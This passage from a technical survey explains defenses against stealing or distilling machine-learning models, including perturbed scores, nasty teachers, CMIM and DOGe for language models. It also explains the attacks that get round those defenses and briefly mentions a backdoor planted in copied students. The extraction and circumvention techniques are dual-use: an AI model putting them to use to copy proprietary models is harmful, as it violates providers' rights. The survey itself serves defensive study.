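A cap on the L1 distance by itself gives the top label some protection. The runner-up can overtake the top class only if the L1 distance exceeds the gap between their scores, which is 0.5 here. Well-trained classifiers are often almost certain, with a gap close to 1, so a provider can distort those answers heavily without changing the label. The label is at risk mainly for ambiguous pictures, where the gap is small.

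### Flattening the scores

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, add a final step called the reverse sigmoid, which replaces each score $y_j$ with

$$\hat y_j=\alpha\left[y_j-\beta\left(s\big(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

Here $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid curve and $s^{-1}(y)=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ undoes it. The provider chooses the strength $\beta$ and the shape $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The step lowers scores above one half and raises scores below it. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, it works like this:

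| True scores | Returned scores | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.546, 0.227, 0.227 | 0.90 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.580, 0.237, 0.183 | 0.24 |

The formula makes the nearly certain answer look less certain than the doubtful one. It is also hard to reverse, because different true scores can give the same result. For example, 0.001 and 0.244 both become 0.30 before rescaling. With two candidates for each score, a copier has up to 1,024 combinations to consider for ten classes.

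Lee and colleagues tested the defense against a copier with 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, while the student's agreement with the original teacher fell from 82% to 40%. On handwritten digits, agreement fell from 93% to 68% with no measurable loss for the teacher.

### Steering the student's training

The reverse sigmoid applies the same formula to every score. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) instead calculate how each possible change would affect a student. A student's update on one picture is $G^{\mathsf T}y$, where $y$ holds the target scores and row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the gradient of the log-probability of class $k$ with respect to the student's parameters. Their method, MAD ("maximizing angular deviation"), looks for returned scores $\tilde y$ that maximize the angle between $G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y$ and $G^{\mathsf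 T}y$ without exceeding the L1 limit.

The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it computes $G$ on a proxy student, a stand-in network of its own. For each class, it calculates how far a score of 100% would turn the update. It then picks the class with the largest angle and blends that answer into the true scores until it reaches the limit. In the example above, if the student's three logits are treated as its only parameters, 100% "car" would turn the update by 9 degrees, "truck" by 111 and "carrot" by 129, so MAD blends in "carrot". At an L1 distance of 0.6, it returns scores of 0.467, 0.133 and 0.400, which turn the update by 58 degrees.

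Updates turned less in a real network. In a CIFAR-10 test where the defense had the student's exact parameters, it turned the updates by an average of 24.9 degrees under an L1 limit of 1, which slows learning but doesn't reverse it. The average turn passed 90 degrees only at a limit of 2, which allows any change to the scores.

Slowing the student was still enough to lower its accuracy. With 50,000 queries on handwritten digits, MAD reduced the student's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the teacher's by less than one percentage point. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's fell by two percentage points.

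Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, push the student in a direction $z$ that the provider chooses. This method, gradient redirection, maximizes

$$\langle G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y,\,z\rangle=\tilde y^{\mathsf T}(Gz)$$

The vector $Gz$ assigns a value to each class, and the returned scores should put as much probability as possible on the classes with high values. Mazeika and colleagues prove that it is optimal to add half the L1 limit to the probability of the highest-value class and take the same amount from the lowest-value classes, starting at the bottom.

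In the running example, let $z$ point directly against the true update. The values are then −0.367 for "car", 0.133 for "truck" and 0.233 for "carrot". With a limit of 0.6, the provider moves 0.3 from "car" to "carrot" and returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. This turns the update by 69 degrees, but "car" and "carrot" now tie. Gradient redirection has no rule that keeps the top label in place, so any higher limit would make it wrong.

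Gradient redirection is faster than MAD, which needs a separate gradient calculation for every class. On CUB200, it took 0.42 seconds per image, compared with 2.66 seconds for MAD on the same graphics card.

The complete defense, called GRAD², uses the same $z$ for all pictures, because pushes computed separately for each one can cancel out. It also trains the proxy student on the copier's own queries, which made the altered scores more effective against the real student. The provider therefore has to collect those queries before it answers them. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider this impractical, partly because the system serving the model would also need the hardware to train another one. Their alternative applies the reverse sigmoid only when the top score is above a threshold, and needs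 no proxy student.

### Altering only some answers

Adaptive misinformation tries to spare ordinary customers by giving wrong answers only to unusual inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that copiers who lack suitable pictures send ones unlike the teacher's training data, and that the teacher tends to give these a low top score. Their defense mixes the true scores $f(x)$ with those of a second model $\hat f(x)$, which they trained to avoid the correct class:

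$$y'=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the teacher's top score and $\tau$ is a threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so the formula works almost like a switch. For a picture with a top score of 0.7, the defense returns the true scores if the threshold is 0.6 and misinformation if it is 0.8. To improve detection, they also trained the teacher to be unsure about unrelated pictures.

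On Flowers-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, this left the student with 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under MAD. The teacher's accuracy was about 91% in both cases, down from 98.2%. Other settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than half a point and the student's by up to 40%.

These teacher accuracies come from test pictures that resemble the training data, so they don't cover honest customers with unusual pictures, such as a gardener who photographs a wilted flower in poor light. The detector can't distinguish the gardener from a copier, so the defense would return a deliberately wrong answer.

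A copier could also keep only the answers with high top scores, which probably come from the true model. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest matching the confidence of the two models to prevent this. They also argue that such a copier would need far more queries, since few of the unusual pictures get an answer from the true model.

Another selective defense adds noise near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the label. As the earlier example of searching for a jump in the score showed, answers there are especially useful for reconstructing a model. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, base their noise on differential privacy, a mathematical framework that uses randomness to limit how much an answer can reveal. A standard mechanism of this kind for yes-or-no answers returns the true label with probability

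$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite label otherwise. At $\varepsilon=1$, 73% of the answers in the noisy zone are true. A copier searching for the boundary would often turn the wrong way inside that zone. Customers whose inputs fall there would get a wrong label 27% of the time, while everyone else would get normal answers.

### Comparing the defenses at equal cost

Papers that propose a defense choose different teachers, copiers and strengths, so their figures are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues ran several defenses under the same conditions, against copiers with pictures similar to the teacher's training data. The undefended teachers scored 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 75.0% on CIFAR-100. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent, first with each defense strong enough to cost the teacher one percentage point, and then with an average L1 distance of 0.5:

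| Defense | CIFAR-10, teacher loses 1 point | CIFAR-100, teacher loses 1 point | CIFAR-10, L1 = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, L1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 64.5 |
| Random changes | 90.2 | 61.5 | 90.7 | 61.5 |
| Reverse sigmoid | – | – | 90.7 | 62.0 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 89.6 | 61.8 | 87.9 | 58.2 |
| MAD | 87.4 | 57.0 | 90.5 | 57.4 |
| GRAD² | 83.6 | 56.6 | 84.5 | 55.9 |

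The reverse sigmoid has no entry in the first two columns because it distorted the scores by more than 1 before the teacher lost a point. Its strong results in the original paper depended on changes that large.

GRAD² did best in every column, but the copier's CIFAR-10 student still reached about 84% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, GRAD²'s lead was smaller than it looks, since MAD came within 0.4 points at equal teacher accuracy. GRAD² also had the advantage of a proxy student trained on the copier's queries.

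How well adaptive misinformation works depends heavily on which pictures the copier sends. When the copier of a CUB200 bird classifier used a general picture collection, adaptive misinformation cut student accuracy from 58.7% to 35.3% with a one-point loss in teacher accuracy, while GRAD² cut it only to 42.1%. Generated pictures are now easy to obtain, so a provider can't count on copiers sending unsuitable ones.

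### Training on the label alone

A copier can ignore the altered scores and train on the top label, so a defense that always preserves that label can never protect a model better than withholding the scores would. Its advantage is that customers still get approximate scores.

Lee and colleagues accept this limit and say they aim to force copiers to use labels. Against the reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10, a label-only student agreed with the teacher 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a student trained on undefended scores. The label-only copier needed 19,200 queries, four times as many as with true scores. Orekondy and colleagues found that a label-only copier could regain all the accuracy lost to a version of MAD that always preserves the top label.

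Ordinary MAD can change the top label, and a student trained only on those labels scored nine points lower than it did without the defense. The false labels fall mostly on ambiguous pictures, where the top scores are close. A copier with suitable pictures has fewer ambiguous ones than a copier with unrelated pictures, so it should be harder to mislead.

Better training methods can also make false labels less damaging. *Black-Box Dissector* tested two kinds of label-only copier on CIFAR-10, each with 30,000 queries. One trained on the labels in the ordinary way, and the other used the paper's own method. The table gives accuracies in percent:

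| Defense | Teacher | Ordinary student | Black-Box Dissector student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 74.4 | 80.5 |
| Adaptive misinformation, threshold 0.7 | 89.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| Adaptive misinformation, threshold 0.9 | 85.1 | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| MAD, limit 0.5 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| MAD, limit 0.8 | 89.5 | 58.0 | 79.2 |

At the highest threshold, adaptive misinformation lowered the teacher's accuracy by 6.4 points and the Black-Box Dissector student's by 6.1. At its higher limit, MAD lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2.1 points and the same student's by 1.2. At these settings, both defenses reduced accuracy more for honest customers than for the copier.

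Much of this resistance comes from training the student partly on its own earlier predictions, averaged over copies of a picture with random areas masked. This makes the student less likely to memorize individual false labels. Without this step, the student's accuracy under the strongest adaptive misinformation fell from 74.4% to 61.8%.

### Averaging out random noise

Independent random noise is the easiest kind of change to remove. If a copier sends the same picture $n$ times and averages the scores, the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$. A hundred repeats reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01.

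A copier can clean labels in the same way. If an API flips a yes-or-no label 30% of the time, the majority answer from 21 repeats is wrong only 2.6% of the time. For a flip probability $\rho$, the number of repeats needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, so it becomes very large only as $\rho$ approaches one half, where the answers are useless to customers too. This arithmetic applies to the random changes that Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered in 2019 as a defense for linear classifiers. It also applies to noise near a decision boundary if the API draws new noise for every query.

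A provider can stop a copier from averaging out the changes by always giving the same picture the same altered answer. MAD does this, and Orekondy and colleagues found that repeated queries didn't defeat it, even when the copier cropped or flipped the pictures.

Keeping the noise fixed doesn't solve the whole problem, because training also averages out errors. A student trains on thousands of pictures of cars, and if the errors in their scores are independent, they push the student in different directions and largely cancel. This probably explains why random changes in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison lowered the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy by less than one point. An effective defense needs errors that add up across many pictures, which is why GRAD² pushes the student in the same direction every time. However, a copier could learn a consistent pattern and reverse it.

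### Undoing the changes

A copier who knows or guesses the defense can apply it to their own models to produce pairs of true and altered scores, then train a neural network on those pairs to turn altered scores back into true ones. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) developed an attack of this kind in *D-DAE*, and *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* presents a framework with the same purpose.

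Lee and colleagues had tried a simpler version against the reverse sigmoid. They trained a small network on 16,670 pairs of true and altered outputs, and it recovered part of the lost information. A student trained on the recovered scores still agreed with the teacher only 22% of the time, much less than one trained on labels. Later attacks did better. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks can significantly weaken the earlier defenses.

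Tang and colleagues also describe the best possible way to reconstruct the true scores, which they call the Bayes attack. The copier averages every set of true scores that the defense would have turned into the returned ones.

Suppose a defense moves 0.2 from the highest-scoring class to the lowest without changing the top label, and returns (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Apart from exact ties, the true scores must be either (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) or (0.7, 0, 0.3). A copier can average the two to get (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If the first set is the true one, the average recovers the top score exactly and cuts the L1 error from 0.4 to 0.2.

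A complete list would be far too long for a real classifier, so Tang and colleagues approximate it by sampling likely candidates. They leave random defenses out of the analysis because a copier with unlimited queries could average the noise away and then treat what remains as a fixed rule.

### ModelGuard and newer defenses

*ModelGuard* contains two defenses that both cap the L1 distance and preserve the top label. ModelGuard-W assumes that the copier trains directly on the returned scores, and shifts probability toward the least likely classes. For true scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an L1 limit of 0.6, it would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the same scores that gradient redirection gave above. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ModelGuard-W may fail against a copier who reconstructs the true scores.

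ModelGuard-S is designed for that copier. It uses a lower bound on the error that any reconstruction must make:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde Y-Y\rVert_2^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of pictures, $C$ the number of classes, $Y$ the true scores, $\hat Y$ the returned scores and $\tilde Y$ the copier's reconstruction. The conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the returned ones are known. If every score could lie anywhere in a range, doubling the range's width would quadruple the bound. ModelGuard-S is therefore designed to make each returned answer compatible with as many different true answers as the L1 limit permits. Tang and colleagues report that it balanced protection and utility much better than earlier defenses did when copiers adapted.

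This guarantee holds for every method of reconstruction, so it is stronger than one that relies on a particular formula being hard to reverse. But it covers only the recovery of the scores, and a copier mainly wants an accurate student. ModelGuard-S still returns the correct top label, and in the label-only experiments from 2026 described earlier, a copier with suitable pictures needed little more than that label.

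*Model Privacy* (2025) develops a more general theory of the trade-off between protection and utility, including worst-case guarantees against copiers whose method the provider doesn't know. *HoneypotNet* (2025) instead tries to plant a backdoor in the student, a hidden weakness that the provider can trigger later. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier shown that in the ideal case, where the provider knows the student's parameters, it can steer the student toward a chosen answer on a secret picture.

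Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, combine altered scores with detection. They consider copiers who have no real pictures and generate their own, with up to 20 million queries. Against the strongest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, the older defenses gave mixed results:

| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 91.8% | 69.1% |
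| MAD | 95.2% | 69.6% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Model-Guardian | 95.5% | 14.9% |

The reverse sigmoid and MAD look much better here than in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is that these copiers trained on the returned scores and did not switch to labels.

Model-Guardian changes scores only mildly. When its detector flags a picture as generated, it adds the same constant to every score and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a constant of 1, true scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.425, 0.300 and 0.275. The top label stays the same, and anyone who knows the constant can recover the original scores. A copier could estimate the constant from confident answers, where the lowest true scores are almost zero.

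Most of the protection therefore probably comes from the detector, which also controls access. Model-Guardian cuts a user off after 50,000 queries if it has flagged more than half of them. A copier whose generated pictures kept triggering the detector would need about 400 accounts to send its 20 million queries.

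## Can a model be trained so that its outputs do not teach?

The defenses in the previous section alter scores after the model has computed them. A provider can instead train the model to compute scores that are bad training targets, which adds no work when a query arrives. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for image classifiers and called such a model a "nasty teacher".

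### The nasty teacher

To make one, the provider trains an ordinary classifier and freezes it. It then trains another network, normally of the same design, to minimize

$$\mathcal L=\text{CE}(q,y)-\omega\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(q^{(\tau)}\,\|\,a^{(\tau)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $q$ and $a$ are the probabilities from the new network and the ordinary one, and the superscript marks probabilities softened at temperature $\tau$. The cross-entropy term keeps the new network's answers accurate. The KL divergence has a minus sign, so training pushes the new network's probabilities away from the ordinary network's, and $\omega$ sets how strongly.

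These goals are compatible because the cross-entropy with a hard label depends only on the probability of the correct class. The network can rearrange the other probabilities at no cost. Take the photograph of the BMW from the first section and swap the logits of "garbage truck" and "carrot":

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Nasty logits | 6 | −2 | 2 |
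| Ordinary probabilities, T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Nasty probabilities, T = 4 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

Both classifiers predict "car" with a cross-entropy of 0.018. But a student trained on the nasty classifier's scores learns that a BMW looks more like a carrot than like a truck. The KL divergence between the two classifiers' probabilities is 0.155 at a temperature of 4 and only 0.07 at 1, where "car" gets nearly all the probability and little is left for the other classes.

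Nasty teachers give a few wrong classes softened scores almost as high as the right one. A picture of a bird, for instance, might also score highly as a dog. Ma, Chen and colleagues suspect that these extra high scores mislead student models.

They tested the method with students that had the teacher's full training set, including the true labels. The training loss put 90% of its weight on the teacher's softened scores and 10% on the labels. On CIFAR-100, the nasty version of one teacher, a ResNet-50, scored 77.1%, compared with 78.1% for the ordinary version. The students' accuracies, in percent, were:

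| Student | True labels only | With ordinary teacher | With nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 3.4 |

The nasty teacher also hurt students that used a temperature of 1, and students that had no real images and generated their own. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a student trained on generated images fell from 92.5% to 86.2%. The teachers themselves usually lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and at most 2.6.

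MobileNetV2's collapse to 3.4% overstates how much the defense protects. A copier would notice the collapse immediately and could get 69.1% by ignoring the teacher and training on the labels. The defense can therefore deprive such a copier of at most the 3.7 points that an ordinary teacher would have added.

### Learning from a nasty teacher anyway

A neural network processes a picture in stages. Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* that a teacher has less influence, good or bad, when its scores train only the student's early stages. Their "skeptical student" has an extra classifier attached halfway through the network. The teacher's scores train that classifier and the stages before it, while the true labels train the whole network. A second extra classifier, further along, learns from the student's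 own final output. The copier removes both extra classifiers after training.

On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student with a nasty ResNet-18 teacher from 7.1% to 66.6%. Training on true labels alone gave 69.2%, so the skeptical student had learned mostly without the teacher's help. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ResNet-18 student reached 65.8%, compared with 63.1% from labels alone, though learning from its own output may account for that gain.

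Distilling twice doesn't remove the problem. Kundu and colleagues trained a student on a nasty teacher, then used that student to teach another of the same design. The second student scored 71.0%, compared with 77.6% for one trained on labels alone.

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) tries to repair the scores. One of its attacks, high-temperature composition, softens the scores much more than usual, often at a temperature of 50 or higher, and then mixes in the true label. In the BMW example, a temperature of 50 turns the nasty probabilities into 36.0% car, 30.7% truck and 33.3% carrot. Carrot still scores higher than truck, but the gap is so small that the mistake hardly affects training. At very high temperatures this becomes label smoothing, a standard training trick that mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. Some of the improvement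 may therefore come from the smoothing and not from the teacher.

Their other attack is meant to recover the ordinary teacher's scores. The copier uses the nasty-teacher loss to train an accurate network whose scores differ from the nasty teacher's, then trains another whose scores differ from the first network's, and so on, with up to four models in the sequence. Each model has false peaks in different places, so averaging their outputs weakens the peaks and keeps the similarities between classes that all the models share. On CIFAR-100, the averaged scores had a KL divergence of 5.8 from the ordinary ResNet-18's scores, compared with 14.6 for the nasty version.

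The table compares the attacks on students of a nasty ResNet-50, again in percent:

| Training | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 68.9 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| Ordinary teacher | 72.2 | 73.9 | 57.8 |
| Nasty teacher, ordinary student | 3.0 | 62.8 | 1.1 |
| Nasty teacher, skeptical student | 66.7 | 70.0 | 48.2 |
| Nasty teacher, high-temperature composition | 70.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
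| Nasty teacher, averaged sequence | 71.7 | 73.3 | 59.5 |

In the first column, the averaged sequence recovered about five-sixths of the benefit of an ordinary teacher. In the last column it did better than the ordinary teacher, perhaps because Jandial and colleagues tuned the training settings for their attacks but used fixed settings for ordinary distillation.

A copier who has images but no labels depends more on the teacher. In that setting, high-temperature composition raised a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%.

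Jandial and colleagues also used a model from their sequence as a stronger nasty teacher. It lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of an ordinary ShuffleNetV2 student from 63.2% to 54.0%, but its own accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 78.0% for an undefended model.

### Removing everything except the label

A nasty teacher's scores still vary from picture to picture, and the attacks exploit that variation. In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) try to remove it, so that every picture of a car gets the same scores.

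Conditional mutual information measures how much variation remains. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ its true label and $\hat Y$ a label drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities $q_X$. Then

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=\mathbb E\big[\text{KL}(q_X\,\|\,s_Y)\big],\qquad s_y=\mathbb E[q_X\mid Y=y]$$

In words, average the classifier's scores over all pictures with the same label, then measure how far each picture's scores typically are from that average. Suppose the label "car" covers just two photographs:

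| Photograph | Car | Truck | KL from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.164 |
| Boxy van | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.21 | |

The conditional mutual information is the mean of the last column, about 0.13. It would be zero if the classifier returned 0.79 and 0.21 for both photographs. A student then could not learn from the scores that the van is close to the border with trucks. It would get one fixed target for each class, which is about as useful as label smoothing.

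Low variation at temperature 1 isn't enough, because a copier can change the temperature, even separately for each class. For three classes that Ye and colleagues examined in an ordinary classifier, the measure peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4. Their training method, CMIM, therefore penalizes the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{CE}+\lambda\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{\alpha_y} I(X;\hat Y^{\alpha_y}\mid Y=y)$$

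Here $\alpha_y=1/T_y$, where $T_y$ is the temperature used for class $y$. The maximum is hard to compute during training, so it is approximated by an average over many temperatures that gives most of the weight to the largest values.

By their definition, a teacher is undistillable if no method of learning from its scores beats training the same student alone with label smoothing. They tried seven methods against CMIM and several older defenses. One was the "stingy teacher", which Haoyu Ma and others had proposed in 2022. It keeps only the highest tenth of an ordinary classifier's scores, so it needs no retraining. The table shows the best CIFAR-100 student that any of the seven methods produced, in percent:

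| Defense | ResNet-50 teacher, ResNet-18 student | VGG16 teacher, VGG11 student |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher, label smoothing | 78.76 | 71.94 |
| Nasty teacher | 79.26 | 73.44 |
| Stingy teacher | 79.02 | 72.09 |
| MAD | 78.79 | 72.08 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 78.88 | 72.04 |
| CMIM | 78.64 | 71.87 |

The largest gain, 1.5 points over label smoothing, came when an attack on the nasty teacher learned to transform the scores while training the student. Only CMIM passed the test, and it passed for every pair of models, including two on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The CMIM teachers were also slightly more accurate than ordinary ones.

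But the margins are tiny. CMIM passed by 0.07 points in the right-hand column, and MAD failed by 0.03 in the left-hand one. The result also depends on the strength of the label smoothing, which Ye and colleagues chose from 13 values so that the baseline would beat the copied students. For one close case they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and label smoothing won each time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. They acknowledge that they have not proved that a CMIM model is undistillable. The comparison also has no undefended teacher, so it doesn't show how much there was to protect.

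For an API, the definition of "undistillable" matters more than the margins. Conditioning on $Y$ assumes that the copier already has the true labels. A copier who has only pictures gets the labels from the teacher, and a CMIM teacher's labels are at least as accurate as an ordinary teacher's. So a model can be undistillable in this sense and still be easy to copy from its top answers.

### Altering a language model's logits

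Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply the same measure to language models. $X$ is now the text so far, $Y$ is the correct next token and $Z$ is the vector of logits. They leave the model's weights alone and multiply the logits by a learned matrix, $Z'=MZ$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full matrix would have ten billion entries, so they use

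$$M=E+AB$$

where $E$ is the identity matrix, $A$ has 32 columns and $B$ has 32 rows. That leaves 6.4 million numbers to learn.

They prove that multiplying by a matrix can't increase the conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;Z\mid Y)\ge I(X;Z'\mid Y)$$

This inequality is weaker than it may sound, because its two sides can be equal. Doubling every logit changes the scores but destroys no information, since anyone can halve them again. The same is true of multiplying by any invertible matrix, and an identity matrix plus a small learned correction is usually invertible. A copier who worked out the matrix could undo it.

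Any protection therefore has to come from how they train the matrix. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_M=\text{CE}+\lambda\cos(g,g')$$

where $g$ is the update that the original logits would give a proxy student and $g'$ is the update from the altered logits. Minimizing the cosine turns the student's training off course, as MAD does for image classifiers. In one run the angle reached about 102 degrees, so the altered logits pushed the proxy slightly backward.

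The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same families, which share their teacher's tokenizer. Each student trained on ordinary reference text and on the teacher's logits for that text, with equal weight. These are the GSM8K accuracies, in percent, for the classical distillation method:

| Student | Text only | Text and original logits | Text and altered logits |
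|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39 | 73.09 | 71.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83 | 62.85 | 58.53 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.54 | 38.06 | 35.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85 | 46.25 | 42.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.40 | 23.96 | 20.09 |

The altered logits hurt every student, but the copier can discard them and train on the text alone. With that option, the copier loses 1.4 points with the largest Qwen student, 4.0 with the middle one and 1.5 with the smallest. It loses nothing with the two Llama students, because the original logits didn't help them. The largest Qwen student still gained more than three points from the altered logits.

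On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the defense lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. The largest student's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 44.0% if it kept training on the teacher's logits, but only to 49.4% if it trained on text alone. On these figures, the defense lowers accuracy by 3.4 points for customers and by 1.4 points for a copier who switches to text alone, or by 3.2 points if that copier would otherwise have used the best distillation method in the study.

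The defense also worked better against the proxy models than against other students, lowering accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 8.8 points for the proxies and 4.5 points for the others.

### Do these results carry over to text?

The experiments of Fang and colleagues also help answer the earlier question of how much soft labels help a language-model student. For MMLU, they had Qwen2.5-7B write 15,000 short explanations with correct answers, then trained students on that text with and without the same model's logits. The logits added 0.6, 2.7 and 1.1 points for the three sizes of Qwen student. The students received logits for the whole vocabulary, which is more than commercial APIs return.

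That suggests that any defense that only makes soft labels useless can offer only limited protection. Fang and colleagues point out that if the logits carried no information beyond the correct token, distilling from them would be the same as fine-tuning on the text. That may be acceptable for an image classifier, but fine-tuning on the text is already the usual way to copy a language model.

Misleading soft labels don't help against a text-only copier either. Suppose a provider trains the model from the earlier example to give "Canberra" 80%, "located" 15% and "Sydney" 3%, swapping the probabilities of the last two. If the API always returns the most likely token, the text is the same as before, and so is the student. If it samples, "located" appears in 15% of the answers instead of 3%, and customers see it as often as the copier does. A language model can mislead a text-only student only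 by writing different words, whereas a classifier can mislead a student through scores that many customers never look at.

The results on nasty teachers and conditional mutual information therefore give little evidence about copying through a chat API. Fang and colleagues didn't test text-only copying of the defended model. To affect text-only copying, a defense has to change the text where customers will tolerate changes, and the most obvious place is the reasoning before the final answer.

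### DOGe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, take this approach. The name stands for "defensive output generation". They retrain only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a logit for each token. A provider can store the new layer separately and switch it on or off without touching the rest of the model. Written as a quantity to minimize, the objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t m_t\,\text{KL}\big(P_t\,\|\,P_t^{(i)}\big)$$

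$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which keeps the model accurate. $P_t$ is the model's distribution for token $t$, and $P_t^{(i)}$ is proxy student $i$'s prediction. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer. Training thus pushes the reasoning, but not the answer, toward tokens to which small models assign low probability. Antidistillation sampling serves a similar purpose but doesn't change the model's weights.

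Unexpected text may still teach a student model well. A clever step in a proof is unexpected to a small model, and may be just what it needs to learn. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that the defense will harm students, but it assumes that students learn well from text to which the proxies assign high probability, and badly from text far from that. This assumption is most of what needs to be proved, so the case for DOGe depends on experiments.

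In the main tests, the last layer was trained for 100 steps on GSM8K problems, with one proxy from the Qwen family. Students from other families were then fine-tuned on the defended model's text. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher. ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge, respectively.

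| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the students lost 8 to 23 points, and the teacher gained about two points on GSM8K. These are large losses for students trained only on text, and they extend to subjects that the defensive training didn't cover. Adding a second proxy changed the results by less than a point.

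The significance of these losses depends on the baseline, which the paper describes inconsistently. It defines the "original" student in one place as a student distilled from the undefended teacher, and in another as the pretrained model before any distillation. If the baseline is the pretrained model, distilling from the defended teacher made the student worse than it was before; otherwise, the student may still have improved.

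The strength of the defense is also hard to set. At $\lambda=10^{-5}$ the defense gave only modest protection, and at $10^{-4}$ the accuracy of both teacher and student fell almost to zero. The results above use $3\times10^{-5}$, and Li and colleagues say that finding a good value takes an extensive search.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) supports the claim that a defended model can keep its benchmark scores. It adjusts Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B against small models from the same families. The "undistillable" versions matched or beat the originals on most benchmarks and lost less than a point on the rest. Reversing the sign of one parameter makes the teacher easier to distill instead of harder.

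DOGe does affect how the reasoning reads, though. In a typical output, it is coherent but full of doubtful phrases and needless rechecking. In a failed one, which Li and colleagues call rare, it is a meaningless mixture of languages that still ends in the right answer. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to judge whether samples of the defended reasoning sounded natural:

| Test | Reasoning judged unnatural |
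|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% |
| MATH | 31% |
| ARC | 19% |
| CommonsenseQA | 28% |

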